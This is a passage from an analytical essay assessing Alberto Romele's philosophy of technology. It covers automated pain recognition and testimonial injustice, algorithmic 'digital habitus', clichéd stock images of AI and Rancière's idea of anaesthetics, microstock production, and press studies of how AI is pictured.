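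He connects the danger with what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice, which occurs when a listener gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves. *Inaudible and invisible*, an article on pain and recognition, explains that the concept fits imperfectly because Fricker had prejudice in mind. A doctor who trusts a sensor over a patient need not be prejudiced against anyone, but the patient still goes unheard.

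Romele also worries about habits. The American philosopher John Dewey thought good habits are flexible and adapt to the situation. Someone with a bad back may learn which movements hurt, and when it's worth putting up with the pain. If she stops whenever her watch buzzes, she has acquired a mechanical habit. This is the clearest link between the pain research and *Digital Habitus*, because she would be learning about her body from a device that takes no account of how she describes it.

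He didn't think the problem was built into the technology, and the LOUISA team was trying to avoid it. In the laboratory tests, volunteers did a series of movements while six sensors measured their muscles and a camera filmed them. They told the program whether and where a movement had hurt, and it chose the next one based on their answers and its own analysis. The team was also looking for a way to let volunteers signal when pain began and how strong it was, and gave them questionnaires about the psychological and social sides of pain. Romele admitted that it wasn't yet clear how most of this would work in an app.

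The case for automatic pain detection is strongest where patients can't speak. PainChek, one of the apps Romele describes, is for people such as those with severe Alzheimer's disease, who can't give an account of their pain for the app to replace. *Automated Pain Recognition for Non-clinical Applications* (Loh, Romele and colleagues, 2025) considers the same technology outside hospitals, where users can describe their own pain. An insurer also has a financial reason to prefer a reading that shows no pain. Examining the sensors wouldn't reveal that motive, which supports Romele's complaint about studying devices on their own.

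People in pain already have trouble being believed. *Undermine Sufferers' Testimonies to Avoid Social Impacts of Pain*, an interview study, found this at work, in families and in health care. When one woman cried at a physiotherapist's touch, he told her to see a psychiatrist. In *Automating Misrecognition*, disabled people in Australia describe benefits staff dismissing their knowledge of their own conditions. Naeem (2025), in *AI and the Complexity of Pain*, argues that automation could make this worse, especially for marginalised groups, because the systems rely on a few bodily signs and learn from too narrow a range of people.

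These studies show that the injustice is real and that it can happen without a machine. A sensor might even have helped the woman with the physiotherapist by giving her evidence he would accept. Better engineering won't determine whether readings are used to support patients or to overrule them. *The AI4Pain Grand Challenge 2025*, a competition for pain-recognition systems, found that combining several bodily signals gave better results than any single one. This favours LOUISA's use of several measurements, but people will still need a rule for when the patient and the reading disagree. The safest rule is probably that a reading can be used to support a patient's report but not to overrule it.

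### Is there evidence of an effect on the self?

Romele's main claim is that repeated contact with such systems flattens people's understanding of themselves. He doesn't measure this. In the 2020 article on the self he writes only that one "might reasonably suppose" an important effect, and *Digital Habitus* introduces the idea with similar caution. The Tinder study comes closest to evidence, but it documents what advisers tell users to do, and even users who follow the advice may know that they are playing a game.

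Some of Romele's examples support his claim, and others count against it. When *Le Figaro* appeared in his news feed, he recognised it as a mistake, which suggests that a bad recommendation can remind people of who they are. To test his claim, researchers could give some people a personalised feed and others an unsorted one for several months, and compare how each group described themselves before and after. If he is right, the people with the personalised feed should come to speak more of their tastes and less of their plans and commitments.

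A reviewer of the 2020 article asked whether radio and television hadn't already had the same effect. Romele replied that people had expected more freedom from the web than from television, and that algorithms shape habits more finely. Both points may be true, but neither shows that the effect on people is larger. He and Rodighiero acknowledge that they leave aside the ways users can shape their own digital habitus. They call the result a "Dark Bourdieu", since Bourdieu himself hoped that people who understood their constraints could become freer. A critic can legitimately leave this out, but then the theory can't be used to judge how common the flattening is.

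His examples also come mostly from systems that treat words and clicks as evidence of people's tastes. Chatbots are harder for his account to explain, because people tell them about quarrels and plans in whole sentences, and the answer depends on the story. Chatbots might still encourage people to tell the same few stories about themselves, but by a different mechanism from the one he describes.

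The case that algorithms sort people's opportunities is stronger than the case that they flatten people's selves. In *Machine Habitus*, the sociologist Massimo Airoldi treats AI systems as social agents that shape society and are shaped by it. Romele summarises the book as a study of how algorithms learn from existing social classifications and so repeat or reinforce discrimination. Researchers can check this by comparing what a system offers to different groups, without having to find out what anyone thinks of himself. The sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy, whom Romele also discusses, make a similar argument about scores. They use the word "übercapital" for the advantages of being well rated, as when an employer or a landlord looks at a credit report. Someone with a poor score can lose a flat whether or not it changes her view of herself. Mark Coeckelbergh calls Romele's book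 a "timely warning" on the publisher's page, but this doesn't help to settle the matter, because he had already edited a volume with Romele and publishers choose such quotations to sell books.

Romele considers three responses. People could accept that they are creatures of habit and use what the machines reveal to learn what those habits are. They could also resist individually, for instance by giving up some devices, but he worries that this is mostly an option for the well educated. He puts more hope in public institutions, and wants people to have enough knowledge and power over these systems to count as "digital citizens". His example is the European Union's rules on cookie notices, which he regards as a partial step that needs improvement. This example is modest for so large a claim about the self, since a cookie notice lets people refuse some data collection but gives them no control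 over how a company interprets the data it still collects.

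## What does he object to in the way AI is pictured and discussed, and does the evidence support him?

Romele thinks AI ethics overlooks how people communicate about AI. His main example, in a 2022 paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, is *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, which he says doesn't contain a line on the subject in its 881 pages. He expects the reply that such questions belong to the ethics of science communication. He answers that if expectations help determine which systems people build and use, then the pictures and phrases that carry those expectations are part of what AI is. The philosopher Vincent Müller had divided AI ethics into questions about AI systems as tools and questions about them as possible subjects. Romele adds a third area, AI as a technological imaginary.

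Romele overstates the blind spot. He cites Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who wrote in 2020 about how often films and pictures portray AI as white. A project that commissions and collects alternative pictures launched in 2021, according to its guide, Better Images of AI (2023). But Romele had good evidence that institutions were careless about how they pictured AI. Between May and December 2021, he gathered more than a hundred stock images from science communication and marketing on an Instagram account, "ugly.ai". The abstract on PhilPeople lists the usual features of such images as androgynous faces, brains that are half flesh and half circuit, variations on Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam*, and a great deal of blue. *AnAEsthetics*, an undated abstract by Romele on the same theme, adds "luminescent energy balls".

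### The handbook's cover and the test of accuracy

The cover of the Oxford handbook uses a stock image by the Moldovan illustrator Fiodora Chiosea, in which a blue and white face made of floating particles turns into a printed circuit board. Romele noticed that the cover reverses the image. In the original, the circuit board is on the left and the face on the right, so someone who reads from left to right sees a machine becoming almost human, whereas on the cover a human being dissolves into a machine. The designer may only have wanted a better layout, but it looks as if nobody considered what the picture meant.

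His second example comes from a European Commission web page that offered the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI, first published in 2019. A human finger and a robot finger meet at a transparent touch screen, as Adam's and God's almost do in Michelangelo's fresco. The robot is on the right, where God is in the fresco, so the picture could seem to make AI divine. Romele softens this reading by noting that the robot's fingertip glows like E.T.'s in Steven Spielberg's film, which suggests a meeting between two conscious beings.

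He first judges these pictures by a common standard in science communication. Michael Dahlstrom and Shirley Ho proposed in 2012 that anyone who tells a story about science should ask whether it aims at understanding or persuasion, how accurate it needs to be, and whether to tell a story at all. Romele thinks these questions all assume that a story is good to the extent that it leads people back to the science. By that standard the pictures are plainly unethical. Nobody has turned a human head into digital particles, and the artificial hands in real laboratories look very different from the Commission's.

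Romele doubts that any picture of AI could be accurate enough, which is partly why he doesn't conclude that publishers should use more accurate ones. A diagram of a neural network stays close to the algorithm but leaves out what AI does in society. A photograph of a drone shows one use of AI, but the AI itself is hidden inside another machine. Pictures of glowing brains show people's hopes and fears about AI. He considers all of these legitimate under certain conditions, but none sufficient.

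### Anaesthetics

His deeper objection is that the pictures stifle disagreement, an argument he bases on the work of the French philosopher Jacques Rancière. Rancière uses the phrase "distribution of the sensible" for the arrangement that determines what people in a society can see and hear, and whose words count. At a public meeting about a new road, for instance, everyone may treat the engineers' remarks as arguments and the residents' remarks as noise. Rancière calls the order that maintains such an arrangement "police", using the word much more broadly than usual. He reserves "politics" for when people with no recognised part in the arrangement make themselves heard.

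Rancière also gives "disagreement" a special meaning. Two people disagree in his sense when both say "white" but understand different things by it. If one says "white" and the other says "black", they are only contradicting each other. Explaining further won't settle a disagreement, because the two people differ about what they are talking about and sometimes about who is entitled to talk.

Romele's word "anaesthetics" combines aesthetics, in the old Greek sense of perception, with anaesthesia. He claims that people can look at thousands of stock images of AI without thinking critically about it, and that repeated exposure makes non-experts less sensitive to urgent questions and more resigned. Another scholar had called the pictures in popular science "portal images" because they lead people into a subject. Romele calls stock images of AI "screen images" because they separate experts from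 everyone else.

Some of his support for this comes from colour. The historian Michel Pastoureau concluded that blue is the world's favourite colour because it is calm and shocks nobody, and Romele points out that the United Nations and the European Commission both use it. He also searched the Getty Images catalogue in December 2020. The first result for facial recognition and AI showed a businessman using the technology outdoors, with no hint that anyone objects to it. The first result for war and AI showed two robots and a drone in a red, ruined landscape. Romele regards the second picture as a caricature that also prevents serious thought.

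This makes the theory hard to test. If soothing blue pictures and alarming red ones both dull debate, it isn't clear what kind of stock image would count against it. Two search results are also a small sample. His remarks on colour fit the blue pictures well enough, but a publisher may choose a blue cover simply because buyers like blue.

Romele considers the objection that context can make up for a bad picture. He replies that people often scroll past a picture without reading the article or even its title, and that a strong image can weaken the effect of the text around it. The first point is convincing for a news feed but less so for the Oxford handbook, whose readers have hundreds of pages of argument to go with the cover.

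### Pensive or accurate?

Romele's remedy is what Rancière calls a pensive image, which makes viewers think without telling them what to think. Rancière's example is Alexander Gardner's 1865 photograph of Lewis Payne, a young man sentenced to death. Viewers can't tell whether Gardner arranged the pose. Payne's clothes and posture could belong to the present, although the print is obviously old, and his face doesn't reveal what he feels. The photograph's effect comes from these uncertainties and doesn't depend on how faithfully it records the scene.

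Romele's examples for AI are works of art. In *Black Box*, by the French artist Fabien Zocco, black cubes creep about the floor as if alive, and visitors can't work out why they move. *Anatomy of an AI System*, by Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler, is a huge map of the labour, data and natural resources behind the Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker. Viewers can study its details or stand back and feel dizzy. Romele admits that art like this usually reaches only an elite, so he wants stock agencies to sell pictures with the same quality. As a precedent, he mentions a 2016 collection by Getty and the Women's Sport Trust that was meant to change how photographers portray female athletes.

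Better Images of AI puts more weight on accuracy. According to its guide, non-experts tend to confuse AI with robotics or with the androids of science fiction, and people who don't understand what AI is can't argue for how it should or shouldn't affect society. This is a stronger case for accuracy than the one Romele rejects, because it means that useful disagreement depends on accuracy. If a council uses software to decide who gets housing first and the local paper illustrates the story with an android, residents may argue about robots instead of the software.

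Romele's own example of the Echo map supports the case for accurate images, since much of its force comes from what it shows about real supply chains. He is right that accuracy isn't enough, because a correct diagram can be too dull to prompt discussion, but he dismisses accuracy too readily. Vrabič Dežman (2025), in *Images of AI*, combines the two positions. He criticises the dominant style, which he calls the "deep blue sublime", and recommends the Better Images of AI library as a way to reduce its influence.

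### Why the pictures look alike

A year after the paper on ethics, Romele turned to how people make and sell these pictures. In *Microstock images of artificial intelligence*, he and Severo complain that earlier scholars paid too much attention to the messages of stock images and too little to their production. They studied pictures of AI on Shutterstock, 10,000 of them according to Fondazione Bassetti.

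Microstock agencies sell cheap licences to pictures, mostly by little-known contributors who upload them hoping for a sale. A contributor typically assembles a picture in editing software, and the agency's system helps to attach keywords. Customers find pictures through a search engine and rarely look far down the results, so contributors have a strong incentive to make something close to what already sells. Once customers have put a picture on websites and book covers, it affects what later contributors and customers expect AI to look like. Vrabič Dežman likewise blames algorithms for keeping familiar and sensational pictures dominant.

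Romele and Severo call this process "algorithmization" and treat the contributors' work as a form of digital labour, since platforms organise and exploit it. They also argue that AI creates the conditions for its own success, because algorithms help to spread the pictures that feed people's expectations of AI. Image generators reinforce this cycle, since they can be trained on existing stock images and then produce new ones without a human illustrator.

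The study explains well why the pictures are so alike, but it explains much less about why AI succeeds. The same incentives shape stock images of every subject. In the 2022 paper, Romele mentions the famous cliché of a woman laughing alone with her salad, and nobody thinks those photographs gave their subject any power. To show that AI is different, he would need evidence that the pictures affect what people buy, fund or put up with.

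### Who decides what "AI ethics" means?

In the Milan talk, Romele asked for "agonistic" images, meaning images that can provoke a debate. The word comes from the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who holds that conflict is a permanent and valuable part of democracy, provided that opponents treat one another as adversaries with a right to their views rather than as enemies to destroy. On this view, a society that seems to agree about everything has usually hidden the people who lost out. Romele uses the idea to describe the struggle between instituted and instituting imaginaries.

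In his newspaper study, Romele looks for this struggle in the phrase "ethics of AI". He examined 117 articles from eight large European newspapers and concluded that the phrase is a floating signifier. He borrowed the term from Ernesto Laclau, Mouffe's frequent co-author, who used it for an expression vague enough for rival groups to give it their own meanings. "Freedom" is an example, since both supporters and opponents of higher taxes appeal to it.

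According to Fondazione Bassetti, Romele found that three groups used the phrase "AI ethics" differently. Public institutions mostly treated AI ethics as a matter of rules, companies treated it as a problem that better technology would solve, and researchers used the phrase to criticise companies. Each group also had its own idea of how to put ethics into practice. Romele thinks whoever wins this contest over its meaning will be able to define what counts as ethically acceptable AI. Newspapers can show how groups use a phrase in public, but they are a poor guide to who is winning, which depends more on laws, budgets and contracts.

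The finding also complicates his argument about pictures. If institutions, companies and researchers openly dispute the meaning of AI ethics in the press, then pictures of blue faces haven't stopped everyone from disagreeing. Romele could answer that all three groups are insiders and that he was worried about outsiders. Rancière would probably give this distinction more weight than Mouffe would. He thinks the most important disagreement begins when someone who isn't a recognised party speaks, and benefit claimants or warehouse workers don't form a group of their own in Romele's results.

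Romele extends this suspicion to AI ethics as a whole. Many guidelines are attempts to find universal principles such as transparency and beneficence. In a 2019 review, Anna Jobin and colleagues found that the guidelines converge on some principles, but that people disagree again when they try to apply them. Most writers see this disagreement as an obstacle, but Romele sees it as a resource. He even suspects that some efforts to include marginalised groups serve to calm their disagreement. This is a useful warning about consultations where the organisers have already made up their minds. But someone refused a loan by an algorithm also needs a rule and an official to apply it. That requires settling the argument, at least for a while, and Romele says much less about how to do that than about how to start arguments.

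Memes are his most promising candidates for agonistic images. He sorted 2,000 of them into apocalyptic, ironic, educational and economic types, and asks whether they could dismantle the present debate from below, a possibility he calls unexplored. Memes are made by people no publisher has commissioned, which fits Rancière's idea of politics. But they also depend on familiar clichés, so a joke about a killer robot may mock the cliché or simply spread it. Sorting memes by theme can't show which happens, so Romele would have to study how people share and respond to them.

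He has also applied his approach to AI in education, in an article listed on PhilPeople about how imaginaries affect the way people understand and use such systems. Companies hope to fit lessons to each pupil and automate parts of a teacher's job. PhilPeople lists nothing by Romele on catastrophic risk from AI or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

### Do such pictures dominate, and do they dull debate?

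The most direct check on how common the clichés are is a study of the German press, published in the *Journal of Science Communication* in April 2025. The researchers analysed 818 pictures from 589 articles about AI in six national newspapers and magazines. They compared 2019 with the year beginning in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They listed every object they could identify in each picture, so one picture could count as showing both a person and a robot.

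| Share of all objects in the pictures | 2019 | November 2022 to October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 44% | 45% |
| Robots | 16% | 7% |
| Computers | 9% | 13% |

Only 67 of the 1,009 objects in the later period were robots, though nearly all of these were of the humanoid kind that critics dislike. Robots illustrated just 8 per cent of the articles on generative AI, the kind that produces text or pictures. The articles also differed in emphasis. Those that stressed opportunities were the largest group in both periods, at 27 and then 22 per cent, but those that stressed risks were close behind, at 22 and then 21 per cent.

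These results are evidence against the claim that robots dominate pictures of AI everywhere. They are weaker evidence against the 2022 paper, which was about book covers, university websites and official publications. A national newspaper can send a photographer to take a portrait, while a university department advertising a lecture is more likely to search a stock catalogue. Most of the people in the German pictures were the subjects of the articles, so the pictures were often not meant to show AI at all. Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *The thousand faces of images in AI news*, used an algorithm to group pictures from the website AITopics and found that robots were the most common type and had become more common between 2015 and 2019. The clichés are evidently more common in some sources and years than in others.

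The professions that appeared most often in the German study were scientists, managers, and artists or musicians, which gives Romele some support. Such pictures show readers whose views on AI matter, which is close to what Rancière meant by a distribution of the sensible. But a scientist's portrait does this without blue light or floating particles, so the gap between experts and outsiders may have little to do with the style of stock images.

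The 2022 paper claimed that the pictures dull debate, but it didn't test their effect on viewers. Romele addressed that effect in *How effective are depictions of AI?*, published in *AI and Society* in October 2025. The abstract on PhilPeople says that the actual effectiveness of such pictures "remains an open question", which is much less confident than the 2022 claim. The experiment tests whether the pictures influence people at all and how stock images compare with other kinds, using an idea of effectiveness from Aristotle's theory of rhetoric. The PhilPeople entry doesn't give the results.

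Research on wording gives some reason for doubt. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports that describing AI in human terms had a negligible immediate effect on readers' views, while texts explicitly about AI's risks did change them. If pictures work similarly, a robot on the cover may matter less than the article's content. But the finding may not apply to pictures, and a single-session study can't rule out the slow effect of repeated contact that Romele has in mind.

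Bingaman, Brewer and Paintsil (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, examined how pictures and the framing of a text affect support for AI. Romele's theory is about whether people still feel able to question AI. A survey of support would miss the resignation he describes, because someone could strongly dislike AI and still think there was no point in objecting.

*Generic visuals in the news as public images* (2025) offers more direct evidence about engagement, though it isn't about AI. When people discussed the generic pictures that accompany news stories, they responded with emotion and recalled their own experiences, and some went beyond the dominant account of an issue. So a clichéd picture doesn't necessarily stop people from thinking. AI may still be a harder case, because most people can connect a stock photograph of a hospital ward with their own lives much more easily than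 a glowing blue brain.
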